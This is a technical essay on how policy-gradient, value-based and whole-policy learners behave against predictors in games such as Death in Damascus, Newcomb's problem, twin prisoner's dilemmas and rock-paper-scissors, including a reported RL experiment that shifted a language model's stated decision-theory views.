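REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, estimates the slope from sampled actions. After each action, it multiplies the reward by the action's score and adds a small multiple of the result to the preferences. The score is the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability. With x as the preference for Damascus over Aleppo, the score is 1 − p after staying and −p after fleeing. A high reward therefore makes the sampled action more likely.

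This method is popular because it requires little knowledge of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learner needs only sampled actions, their rewards and the formula for its own policy, so the environment can be a robot, a traffic system or a black box. But the usual derivation assumes that the reward for a given action does not depend on the policy.

We can calculate the average update when it does. The man stays with probability p and then earns R(Damascus, p) on average. He flees with probability 1 − p and then earns R(Aleppo, p). Multiplying by the scores gives

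p(1 − p)R(Damascus, p) − (1 − p)pR(Aleppo, p) = p(1 − p) × (action gap).

The true slope of J with respect to x is p(1 − p) times the sum of the action gap and the reaction term. The estimate averages to p(1 − p) times the action gap, so it omits the reaction term. Each reward reflects Death's response to the current p but doesn't show how that response would change at another p.

Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the omission causes bias, not noise. Subtracting a baseline, a fixed number taken off every reward to reduce noise, doesn't help either. The scores average to zero, so the baseline doesn't change the average update.

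*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives an equation of the same kind for REINFORCE learners that choose between cooperating and defecting. The sign of the reward difference between the two actions determines which way the learners' average behaviour moves.

### Where the two learners settle

The action gap in the travel-cost game is positive below 0.60 and negative above it. A score-function learner that takes small steps therefore moves, on average, to 0.60 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. A full-gradient learner moves to 0.55.

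Suppose both learners start with a fair coin, which earns 0.400. The full-gradient learner climbs to a payoff of 0.405 and stops. The score-function learner passes through the same peak and keeps moving towards the better city. Its payoff is back at 0.400 when its probability of choosing that city reaches 0.60.

The loss is much larger in Bell and colleagues' example of an optimum that fails even weak ratifiability. The first action is better by 1 at every p, so the score-function learner keeps making it more likely, and its return falls from about 0.5 near the peak towards −24. At p = 0.9, the action gap is still 1, but the reaction term is −80 and the return is −15.1. A full-gradient learner would move back to the peak at p = 0.505.

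In Newcomb's problem, with the reduced payoffs of 10 and 5, the action gap is −5 and the reaction term is +10. The score-function learner therefore approaches two-boxing, which earns 5, while the full-gradient learner approaches one-boxing, which earns 10.

Both learners follow the same path when the payoff matrix is symmetric. The reaction term then equals the action gap, so the score-function update is on average exactly half the full gradient, and the score-function learner moves at half the speed. Both of Bell and colleagues' versions of Death in Damascus have symmetric payoff matrices.

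The destinations follow a general rule. With softmax preferences and any number of actions, the score-function learner's average update to the preference for action a is proportional to

π(a)[R(a, π) − J(π)].

This is zero for every action only if all the actions in use have the same value, J(π). Every stationary point of the score-function learner is therefore weakly ratifiable. An interior stationary point, where every action has positive probability, is also strongly ratifiable, because no unused action could be better. A deterministic policy also makes the update zero, even if the other action would earn more, so at the edges only weak ratifiability is certain.

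Stationary points of the full-gradient learner need not be ratifiable in either sense, because they require only that the action gap and the reaction term cancel. At such a point, the action gap is 0.1 in the travel-cost game and 1 in Bell and colleagues' example.

### The theorem for value-based learners

Value-based learners face a similar restriction, because they too compare actions under the predictor's current response. Bell and colleagues prove that these learners can converge only to strongly ratifiable policies if their estimates are accurate in the limit and they become greedy in the limit. Becoming greedy means that the probability of choosing an action with an estimate clearly below the highest one goes to zero. The result applies to states the learner visits infinitely often.

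The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that takes action a with positive probability, although another action is worth d more given the predictor's response. Since the learner's estimates become accurate, it eventually values the better action at least d/2 above a. A learner that becomes greedy then chooses a with a probability that shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption. In the travel-cost game, a value-based learner that kept its probability of staying at 0.55 would eventually estimate the value of staying at 0.45 and of fleeing at 0.35, so it would stop fleeing.

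Bell and colleagues show that three standard update rules (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) produce accurate estimates in continuous environments if the learner stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, tries every action infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. If the learner stops trying some actions, it may never correct its estimates of them, and a second theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. A learner that stopped two-boxing before learning its value could therefore settle on one-boxing.

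Neither theorem guarantees that a learner converges, and neither covers policy-gradient algorithms. But a similar argument works for the averaged score-function update. If p converged to an interior value where the action gap was not zero, x would keep moving in one direction. If the step sizes sum to infinity, x would move in that direction without limit and p would go to 0 or 1, which contradicts the assumption.

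### Group-relative updates and the Kimi experiment

Developers often train language models with group-relative updates. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm reinforces each answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. All the answers come from one policy, so a predictor that reads the policy changes their expected rewards in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, every answer receives the same 10p on average from the opaque box. Subtracting the group average removes it and leaves only the 5 for taking the transparent box as well, so the update favours two-boxing.

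*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) applied such updates to Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. Each of its 32 prompts described a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. Each instance earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 responses to each prompt at every step and scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15.

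If the model and its copy each cooperate independently with probability p, the expected return is J(p) = p, so always cooperating maximizes it. The slope of 1 is the sum of an action gap of −1, because cooperating lowers the model's payoff by 1, and a reaction term of +2, because the copy's cooperation raises it by 2. When 90% of responses cooperate, the expected payoff is 0.8 for a cooperator and 1.8 for a defector. The average is 0.9, so training reinforces defection.

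For a group of 16, the experimenters' general formula for a group's scores gives a defector an advantage of 17/15, or about 1.13, whatever the mix of responses. The advantage exceeds 1 because no response plays against itself, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does.

In some of the environments the lone defector earned 10 instead of 2. If the other payoffs were the same, the expected return there was

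J(p) = p² − p(1 − p) + 10p(1 − p) = 9p − 8p²,

which peaks at p = 9/16, where it is about 2.53. These environments therefore had a mixed optimum at which defecting was better than cooperating by 5.5. Always cooperating earned 1 and always defecting earned 0, but the group-relative update favours defection at every p.

Training converged after 70 steps. One commenter says the average reward fell from 0.95 before training to 0.001 afterwards, and argues that an algorithm that lowers the reward must be faulty. Others reply that standard reinforcement learning should behave this way when copies of a policy affect each other's rewards. Each update is calculated as if the copies' behaviour were fixed, and would improve the model's result if it were. The average reward falls because the copies change too.

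The experimenters mainly wanted to know whether the training would also change the model's stated views. Asked for the correct decision theory, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects and recommends defecting against a copy. On 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes from a benchmark called DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. Asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the model answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

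The shift towards defection follows from the scoring rule, so it is weaker evidence about learning in general than it may appear. The change in stated views is the new finding, but it comes from one model in a simple setting. The experimenters chose that setting to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train production models in environments this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and they have no good estimate of the effect in ordinary training. They also asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory they preferred, and each named a rival, functional decision theory, in all 100 samples.

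The result also depends on the copies drawing their actions independently. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes twins that share both their policy and their randomness. These twins always act alike, so cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0. The problem is then an ordinary bandit, and the score-function update favours cooperation.

### Comparing whole policies

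A learner can measure the full gradient by trying nearby policies if the predictor reacts to each of them. Suppose the man's policy is 0.60 and he tries 0.55 and 0.65, each for many rounds. If Death responds to each trial policy, the average returns are 0.405 and 0.385. The difference of −0.020 over a distance of 0.10 gives a slope of −0.2, which is the slope of J at 0.60. If Death keeps responding to 0.60 during the trials, the comparison measures only the action gap. Both policies then earn 0.400, so the measured slope is zero.

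Evolution strategies work on this principle. They try randomly altered versions of a policy and move towards those that earn more. Commenters on the Kimi experiment suggest that such a method could favour cooperation if both copies receive the same alteration. In the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a version that cooperates with probability p then earns p on average, so more cooperative versions do better. If the opponent keeps the unaltered weights, it cooperates with the same probability in every trial, so less cooperative versions do better.

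Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies and converge to the best of those they consider. They also mention neural networks that predict the expected return from a description of the policy. In principle, evaluating whole policies avoids the failures of value-based learners, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical it is.

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that chooses from a grid of candidate policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which is optimal. A score-function learner would approach two-boxing whatever the predictor's accuracy, because the transparent box always adds 1.

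Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also achieves optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and its asymmetric version. However, the agent in these Newcomb-like environments knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it calculates the best policy rather than learning it. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy-gradient learner in Death in Damascus, so the destinations of 0.55 and 0.60 are predictions from the mathematics.

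### Credit for the predictor's draws

Against a sampling predictor, a learner can also recover the reaction term from single rounds if it sees the prediction. Death's prediction is a second draw from the man's policy, so changing the policy changes the probabilities of both draws. To get the full gradient, the learner multiplies each round's reward by the sum of the two draws' scores and averages the products. Ordinary REINFORCE uses only the score of the man's own action.

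The following table works this out for p = 0.55, the peak of J in the travel-cost game.

| Man | Death | Probability | Reward | Score of the man's action | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Damascus | 0.3025 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Stays | Aleppo | 0.2475 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Flees | Damascus | 0.2475 | 0.8 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Flees | Aleppo | 0.2025 | −0.2 | −0.55 | −1.10 |

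Summing the product of probability, reward and score over the rows gives 0.0248 when only the man's action is scored, which pushes him towards staying more often. When both scores are included, the total is zero, so the learner remains at the peak. Much of the difference comes from the last row, where the man flees and meets Death in Aleppo, because the negative reward now counts against both draws of Aleppo.

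A predictor that takes several samples requires credit for each of them. In Cooper and colleagues' twin example, Theodora decides twice and each decision in effect uses three simulations of Dorothea, so the learner would have to credit six simulated choices as well as the real one. (Cooper and colleagues use a related count of simulations to reconcile causal decision theory with the best policy.)

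When the predictor is a copy that plays the same game, rewarding the team has the same effect. Both copies draw from the same policy, so crediting one player's reward to the other player's action is the same on average as crediting each action with the sum of the two rewards. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the sum is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating adds 1 to the sum whatever the copy does, which matches the slope of J. Commenters on the Kimi experiment also propose rewarding the total to train for good average performance in self-play.

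### A model of the response

If the learner cannot see the predictor's draws, it can still use a differentiable model of how the predictor responds. It then estimates the action gap from experience and calculates the reaction term from the model. For Death in Damascus, the model has to supply the slope of Death's response, which is 1 for a sampling Death. With an estimate m in place of this slope, the reaction term becomes m(1 − 2p), and the learner settles at

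p = 1/2 + 0.1/(1 + m).

This gives 0.55 for a learner that models the correct slope and 0.60 for one that assumes no response. A learner whose model has only half the true slope settles at about 0.567, so even a poor model brings it two thirds of the way from 0.60 to the best policy.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for environments with many states. In one example, a bank's lending policy changes the population's credit scores. The average score moves each period towards a value that depends on the bank's approval rate, and a threshold chosen for the original population earns a different average return from one that accounts for the change.

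Their theorem extends the classical policy gradient, which weights each action by its advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average from that state. The theorem adds two terms. The first is the expected slope of the reward as the policy changes. The second multiplies the advantage by the slope of the log transition probability, which accounts for the policy's effect on where the agent goes next. With a single state, the policy can't affect transitions, so the formula reduces to the action gap's share plus the reaction term.

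The convergence theorem for PePG, Basu and colleagues' algorithm, guarantees that the best policy found during training comes within ε plus a further error of the optimum. More training reduces only ε, so the guarantee is weaker than their claim that PePG converges to performatively optimal policies. The proof assumes bounded rewards, softmax policies, and rewards and transitions that change smoothly and at a limited rate as the policy changes.

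For the family of environments that Basu and colleagues analyse in most detail, this further error is R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards. Returns lie between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so the error is half the range of possible returns. The extra error disappears from their general bound, they note, if the environment's response to the policy fades over time, but a predictor such as Death keeps responding.

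The proof is therefore little help in locating the endpoint in a simple game. In the travel-cost game, the full gradient leads to the optimum simply because J has a single peak.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Basu and colleagues ran PePG in a gridworld, a small navigation task, with 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations per run. Its average return rose from around 0 to about 18, and a variant with entropy regularization reached about 11. Two algorithms that repeatedly retrain to find a stable policy made no comparable progress, and the one from Mandal and colleagues remained near 0.

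These results show that seeking a stable policy can greatly reduce return, but they don't isolate the value of the additional gradient terms, because the main experiments don't include an ordinary policy gradient in the same gridworld. PePG's policy was also still changing between iterations at the end of training, so a return of 18 may not be the optimum. Basu and colleagues say that the gridworld is the only current benchmark for performative reinforcement learning.

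## Telling peaks from saddle points, minima and stalled corners

Full-gradient ascent stops wherever J is level. In the travel-cost game, that happens only at the peak. In other games J is also level at its lowest point, or at a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a trough in others. Softmax learners also slow almost to a halt near deterministic policies, even if J is steep there.

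### The test for a peak

The probability simplex is the set of all policies for one state. With two actions it is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle whose corners are the deterministic policies. Let g(a) be the slope of J with respect to π(a), calculated as if each probability could vary separately. In a game with payoff matrix M, these slopes are the entries of (M + Mᵀ)π. Probabilities sum to one, so the agent can raise one only by lowering another, which means only the differences between the slopes matter.

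Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm*, state the two conditions that a peak on the simplex must satisfy:

1. All the actions in use have the same g, and no unused action has a higher one.
2. J does not curve upwards when probability moves among the actions in use. If y lists the changes in probability, its entries sum to zero and are zero for unused actions, and yᵀHy must not be positive for any such y. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which is M + Mᵀ for a payoff matrix.

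A policy must meet both conditions to be a peak, but one that does may still not be a peak if an unused action ties with those in use. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it and a sampling predictor both choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of action 1, then J = (1 − p)². At p = 1 the slope is zero and only one action is in use, so the policy meets both conditions, yet its return of 0 is the lowest possible. If every unused action has a strictly lower g and the curvature is strictly negative, the policy is a local peak.

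When two actions are in use, the second condition depends only on the sign of J″. In the travel-cost game, J″ is −4 everywhere. In Cooper and colleagues' example of Dorothea and her forgetful twin, J″ is about +7.5 at p ≈ 0.36 and about −13.8 at p ≈ 0.88, so the first is a minimum and the second a peak. The test also finds a peak at p = 0 that solving for a zero slope would miss. The slope of J there is −2, so always defecting is a local peak, with a return of 2.08. A full-gradient learner that starts below p ≈ 0.36 ends at p = 0, although it could get 2.19 at p ≈ 0.88.

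Chen and Huang prove that every stationary point is optimal if the learner adds a regularizer strong enough relative to the environment's response to the policy. Without a regularizer, their condition fails if the rewards respond to the policy at all, so each stationary point needs checking.

### The landscape of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss costs 10, the agent earns −4.5 on average whenever its move differs from that of its sampling opponent. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Rock and paper meet with probability 2rp, so that pairing contributes −9rp. Adding the other pairs gives

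J = −9(rp + ps + sr).

The slope g for each move is −9 times the combined probability of the other two. For rock, for example, it is −9(1 − r). This table applies the first condition to the three kinds of policy at which the gradient is balanced:

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Slopes g | J | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −6, −6, −6 | −3 | minimum |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −4.5, −4.5, −9 | −2.25 | saddle point |
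| (1, 0, 0) | 0, −9, −9 | 0 | peak |

All three pass the first condition. For the second, H has zeros on the diagonal and −9 everywhere else. When the entries of y sum to zero, yᵀHy is 9 times the sum of their squares, which is positive unless y is zero. J therefore curves upwards in every such direction, so no mixture can be a peak. A deterministic policy uses only one action, so no change y is allowed and the policy passes the second condition. Its unused actions have strictly lower slopes, so it is a true peak.

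The payoffs determine the sign of the curvature. If the payoff were 10 for a win and −1 for a loss, the off-diagonal entries of H would be +9 and the even mixture would be the peak.

The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy here. The midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 0) is not even weakly ratifiable. Against an opponent who mixes the same way, paper is worth 0.5 and rock is worth −5, so a score-function learner would not stay there.

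*Outside the Echo Chamber* has a one-line counterpart to this landscape. A model θ produces data at εθ, and its loss on a data point z is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each retraining on the previous model's data multiplies θ by 0.75, so repeated retraining converges to θ = 0, the only stable model. But a model's loss on its own data is (0.5 − 0.75)θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining converges to this loss maximum whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

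### Runs that stall

Softmax learners commonly start with every preference set to zero, which gives each action the same probability. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, this uniform policy is the minimum. The full gradient there is zero, so a learner with exact gradients stays at −3 forever.

To follow a run from elsewhere, it helps to use the natural gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures steps by relative changes in the probabilities instead of changes in the preferences. If ḡ is the average of the slopes, weighted by π, each probability changes at the rate

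π(a)(g(a) − ḡ).

The multiplicative weights update, which Panageas and colleagues study, takes steps of this kind. It multiplies each probability by 1 plus a small multiple of g(a), then rescales. *Accelerated Multiplicative Weights Update Avoids Saddle Points almost always* (2022) derives it as gradient descent under a metric that weights changes in π(a) by 1/π(a).

Suppose the learner starts at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where J = −2.88. The slopes are −5.4, −5.4 and −7.2, so scissors becomes less likely while rock and paper gain equally. With a step size of 0.05, the first multiplicative update gives (0.410, 0.410, 0.180). Rock and paper still have equal slopes at this point and at every later step. After ten steps, scissors has a probability of 0.026 and J is −2.36. Every step raises the return, but the run approaches (1/2, 1/2, 0) and J never rises above −2.25.

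The midpoint is a saddle point because it attracts runs from inside the triangle and repels them along the edge. The slope for scissors there is −9 and the average is −4.5, so the probability of scissors shrinks at a rate of 4.5. If a small amount d of probability moves from paper to rock, rock's slope rises to 9d above the average. Rock has half the probability, so d grows at a rate of 4.5d.

A run that starts with a slight imbalance therefore escapes quickly. From (0.401, 0.399, 0.2), rock's lead over paper grows until the learner always plays rock. Making the initial imbalance a thousand times smaller delays this by only ln(1000)/4.5 ≈ 1.5 units of time, where one unit is the number of steps whose sizes add up to 1. Exact ascent ends at always playing whichever move was most likely at the start. If two moves tie for most likely, it leads to a saddle, and if all three tie, it stays at the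 minimum.

Such ties are rare among random starts. Panageas and colleagues prove that, with small enough fixed steps, the starts from which multiplicative weights converges to a point failing either condition have measure zero, so a random start has no chance of being one. Their result matters here because this saddle lies on the edge of the triangle, which a softmax learner reaches only as a preference goes to minus infinity. Earlier theorems for plain gradient descent cover saddles at interior points. But the result doesn't rule out convergence to the saddle when a programmer initializes all preferences to zero, because that start isn't random.

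### How noise frees a run

Real learners estimate the gradient from samples, and the sampling errors move them off points where the full gradient is zero. One such estimator credits both the agent's draw and the opponent's, so it averages to the full gradient. If a learner using it starts at the even mixture with a step size of 0.01, and the first decisive round is a loss with rock against paper, the reward of −10 lowers the preferences for rock and paper by 0.033 each and raises the preference for scissors by 0.067. The probability of scissors rises to 0.356, and the full gradient now points towards more scissors.

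The start at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) loses its symmetry just as easily. Each round has a 32% chance that exactly one of the two draws is scissors. If the agent plays scissors and loses to rock, the update leaves its preference for paper 0.1 higher than its preference for rock, and the gap tends to grow from then on.

However, the noise has to push in the direction of escape, and this estimator has no noise at the midpoint itself. When both players draw the same move, the reward is zero, and when they draw different moves, the two scores cancel. A learner that landed exactly there would be stuck despite sampling. Baselines are usually used to reduce noise, but subtracting one equal to the average return, −2.25, adds the noise the learner needs to escape. A matching pair of moves then counts as +2.25, which reinforces whichever move both players made.

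The general theory starts from strict saddle points, which have at least one escape direction with nonzero curvature. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the dynamics with gradient descent on the function x² − y². With a step size of 1/4, each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. Starting from 0.000001, y takes 35 steps to reach 1. Gradient descent would stay near this saddle for exponentially long only if it started in an exponentially thin band around y = 0.

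A sequence of saddles can delay gradient descent much more than a single saddle. Du and colleagues construct a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes close to d saddles before reaching a minimum. Each escape takes a constant factor longer than the one before, because gradient descent arrives closer to each new saddle, so the total time is exponential in d. Adding a small random perturbation whenever the gradient is tiny makes every escape about equally fast and the total time polynomial in d. Zuo (2020) argues in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* that, without noise, even two variables are enough for exponential delay.

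Updating one randomly chosen coordinate at a time can also help. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers learners that do this. In the run from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), such a learner would raise the preference for rock in one step without changing the preference for paper, which breaks the tie even with exact gradients. This would not help at the even mixture, where every coordinate's slope is zero.

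*Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (Yang, Zheng and Pan, 2020) bounds the number of samples that policy gradient methods need in ordinary reinforcement learning to reach a point that approximately passes both the slope and the curvature test. If all saddles are strict, the points that pass both tests exactly are local maxima. *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) extends results on escaping saddle points to estimators with some bias, including actor-critic methods, in which a learned value function helps to estimate the gradient. The proof relies on controlling the bias, which is not possible for a score-function learner facing a predictor, because at a mixed optimum the omitted reaction term is as large as the action gap and does not shrink with more data.

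Noise can also determine which of two peaks a learner reaches. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy gradient descent on a loss with one variable, where the worst point is a local maximum. With a small step size ε and noise of finite variance, the learner reaches the minimum of its own basin if it runs for many more than 1/ε steps but far fewer than 1/ε². If it starts too close to the maximum, it can linger there for a long time, and longer when the maximum is flatter. In the twin example, a noisy full-gradient learner that starts near p = 0.36 could linger there and then go either to always defecting or to p = 0.88.

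### Slow corners

Softmax learners can stall at points that are not saddle points. The slope of J with respect to the preference x contains the factor p(1 − p), which goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The gradient in the preferences therefore vanishes at every deterministic policy, whether it is the best or the worst.

In the travel-cost game with c = 0.2, always fleeing is a bad corner. It earns −0.2, and the slope of J there is 2.2, so J rises steeply as soon as p leaves 0. But a softmax learner that starts at p = 0.01 moves x at a rate of only about 0.0099 × 2.16 ≈ 0.021. A change in x then changes p by another factor of p(1 − p), so p grows at the rate

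p²(1 − p)²(2.2 − 4p).

While p is small, this is about 2.2p², and escaping takes roughly 1/(2.2p) units of time. The natural gradient moves p at p(1 − p)(2.2 − 4p), or about 2.2p, so its escape time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Integrating the two equations up to p = 0.25 gives these times:

| Starting p | Plain softmax | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 50.8 | 1.9 |
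| 0.001 | 464 | 3.0 |

From p = 0.01, plain softmax spends 45 of its 51 units just getting to 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, that is about 450 steps during which the policy hardly seems to change. (A learner that keeps a separate preference for each city takes half as long, because both preferences move. The natural gradient's times are the same either way.)

The learner slows down in the same way near good corners. In Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 5, the full-gradient learner approaches one-boxing, and its probability of two-boxing falls like 1/(5t), so its return falls short of the optimum by about 1/t, or 0.01 after 100 units of time.

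This makes the usual numerical test unreliable for softmax policies. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) defines an approximate second-order stationary point as one where the gradient's length and the largest upward curvature, both measured in the learner's parameters, are below some tolerance. At p = 0.01 in the travel-cost game, the slope and curvature in x are both about 0.021. A tolerance of 0.05 would accept this policy, although it earns −0.18 and the peak earns 0.405. The slope in p is 2.16, which clearly rules out a peak. At a corner, it is therefore better to compare g for the action in use with g for the others, which is the first condition above. Always fleeing fails this condition because g is 1.8 for staying and −0.4 for fleeing.

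### What carries over from ordinary bandits

Researchers first analyzed this slowness in bandits with fixed rewards. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that softmax ascent from a bad starting policy spent about 8 million iterations around a sub-optimal corner. From random starts with 20 actions, the shortfall approached zero within 300,000 iterations. Entropy regularization made ascent from the bad start much faster but changed the optimum.

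With three or more actions, a learner can also move towards the wrong corner first. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and whose starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Each action's preference changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average reward, which starts at 0.149. That rate is 0.01 × 0.851 ≈ 0.009 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 ≈ 0.038 for the second-best. The second-best action's preference grows faster only because the learner tries that action more often. Once the second-best action dominates, the remaining probability on the worst action keeps the average below 0.9, so the second-best action still beats the average and its preference can keep growing. The learner needed over 7,000 iterations to escape.

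Mei and Osband's remedy weights each term in the update by a factor that depends on the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). Rare good actions then get full weight, and rare bad ones get almost none. In the limiting version of the rule, the bound on the time to leave the region near the corner grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio. But the advantages come from observed rewards, so in the travel-cost game this learner would still move toward the ratifiable policy and not the peak.

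These results depend on J being linear in the policy. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) makes the assumption explicit in a result on plateaus, which covers any objective linear in π under softmax ascent. If J is linear and the rewards differ, there are no flat points inside the simplex, and exactly one corner is a peak. So a learner that keeps climbing must eventually reach the best action, and Mei and Osband can cite a guarantee that its shortfall shrinks like 1/t. (Even with fixed rewards, this can fail when actions share parameters. The 2026 paper on large action spaces gives a problem with exponentially many local maxima.)

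A predictor makes J curved. J can then have peaks inside the simplex, as in the travel-cost game, or several peaks at its corners, as in rock-paper-scissors, and gradient ascent is no longer guaranteed to reach the best one. The ranking of the actions also now depends on the current policy. Close to a corner, however, the slopes g barely change, so J is nearly linear and the bandit analysis, with g in place of the rewards, still describes how slowly a full-gradient learner leaves. At the policy of always fleeing, the learner behaves as if it faced two actions with fixed rewards 2.2 apart, although the true difference in their values, given Death's response, is only 1.2.

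## When learning cycles

A learner can also cycle forever. If an agent mostly plays rock against a predictor, paper becomes the better move. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors becomes better, and then rock again. This can happen with a score-function learner, but not with a full-gradient learner that takes small steps.

### Climbing a function rules out cycles

Under natural-gradient ascent, each probability changes at the rate π(a)(g(a) − ḡ), where g(a) is the slope of J with respect to π(a) and ḡ is the average slope. J therefore changes at the rate

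Σ g(a)π(a)(g(a) − ḡ) = Σ π(a)(g(a) − ḡ)²,

which is positive everywhere except at a stationary point. If the learner came back to an earlier policy, J would be back at its earlier value, but J has been rising all the time. Plain softmax ascent also raises J continuously, at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient.

The same argument would rule out cycles for a score-function learner if the action values were the slopes of some function G, even if G were not J. With two actions, such a function always exists. In the travel-cost game with c = 0.2, the action gap is 1.2 − 2p, which is the slope of G(p) = 1.2p − p². The score-function learner climbs G, which peaks at the ratifiable policy, p = 0.60.

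With three actions there may be no such function. One example is rock-paper-scissors against a sampling predictor, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose all the probability moves gradually from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. While only rock and paper are in use, paper is always worth exactly 1 more than rock, so G would have to rise by 1 on the first leg, and it would rise by 1 on each of the other two. G would then be 3 higher at the end than at the start, although the policy is the same.

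In a potential game, a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, 2025) study potential games in which the environment also responds to the players' policies. They prove that players who independently follow a natural policy gradient eventually converge to a stable equilibrium, so learning doesn't have to cycle when the environment responds in this way.

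With two actions and a predictor that responds instantly, a continuous-time learner can't cycle, whichever gradient it follows. Its speed and direction depend only on p, so once p has risen past a value, it can't fall back to it. With three actions, the learner can circle a point without doubling back.

### The replicator equation

The average score-function update to the preference for action a is π(a)[R(a, π) − J(π)]. The natural gradient cancels the leading factor π(a), so each preference moves at the rate R(a, π) − J(π). Under softmax, the logarithm of π(a) changes as fast as the preference for a, minus the average rate of change of all the preferences, weighted by π. That average is zero here, so

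dπ(a)/dt = π(a)[R(a, π) − J(π)].

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. There, π(a) is the share of a population that belongs to type a, and it grows if type a reproduces faster than average. Against a sampling predictor, the agent's policy evolves like a population whose members meet at random and play the game M.

Hedge, a common discrete version of the replicator equation, multiplies each probability by exp(ηR(a, π)), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With small steps, it closely follows the equation.

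### Rock-paper-scissors at three sets of stakes

Let a win pay w and a loss cost l, and let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Against a sampling predictor, rock is worth ws − lp, and the other moves follow the same pattern. The expected return is

J = (w − l)(rp + ps + sr).

The even mixture is ratifiable whatever the stakes. To find out whether a learner approaches it, we start from a policy that differs from it by small amounts y, which sum to zero. To first order, the replicator equation becomes dy/dt = My/3. The squared length of y then changes at the rate

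(2/3)yᵀMy = ((l − w)/3) × (squared length of y),

so the length grows at the rate (l − w)/6. Meanwhile y rotates at √3(w + l)/6 radians per unit of time. These two rates are the real and imaginary parts of the eigenvalues of M/3, which describe how small deviations evolve.

| Win pays | Loss costs | J at the even mixture | Eigenvalues | Path of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, the same as everywhere | ±0.58i | closed loops |
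| 1 | 10 | −3, the minimum | 1.5 ± 3.18i | spirals outward |
| 10 | 1 | 3, the maximum | −1.5 ± 3.18i | spirals inward |

When the penalty for losing is 10, a small deviation from the even mixture grows about nineteenfold with each turn around it. Reversing the stakes makes the deviation shrink by the same factor. Plain softmax learners move a third as fast near the even mixture, so their eigenvalues are a third as large and have the same signs.

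The eigenvalues describe only small deviations, but the product rps shows what happens further out. Under the replicator equation its logarithm changes at the rate

(w − l)[1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)],

and the bracket is positive everywhere except at the even mixture. If w is larger than l, the product keeps rising and the learner reaches the even mixture from any starting point inside the triangle. If l is larger, the product keeps falling and the learner moves out towards the edges. With equal stakes the product never changes, so each run stays on a closed loop. J is zero everywhere in this case, so a full-gradient learner doesn't move at all, while a score-function learner circles for ever without gaining or losing anything on average.

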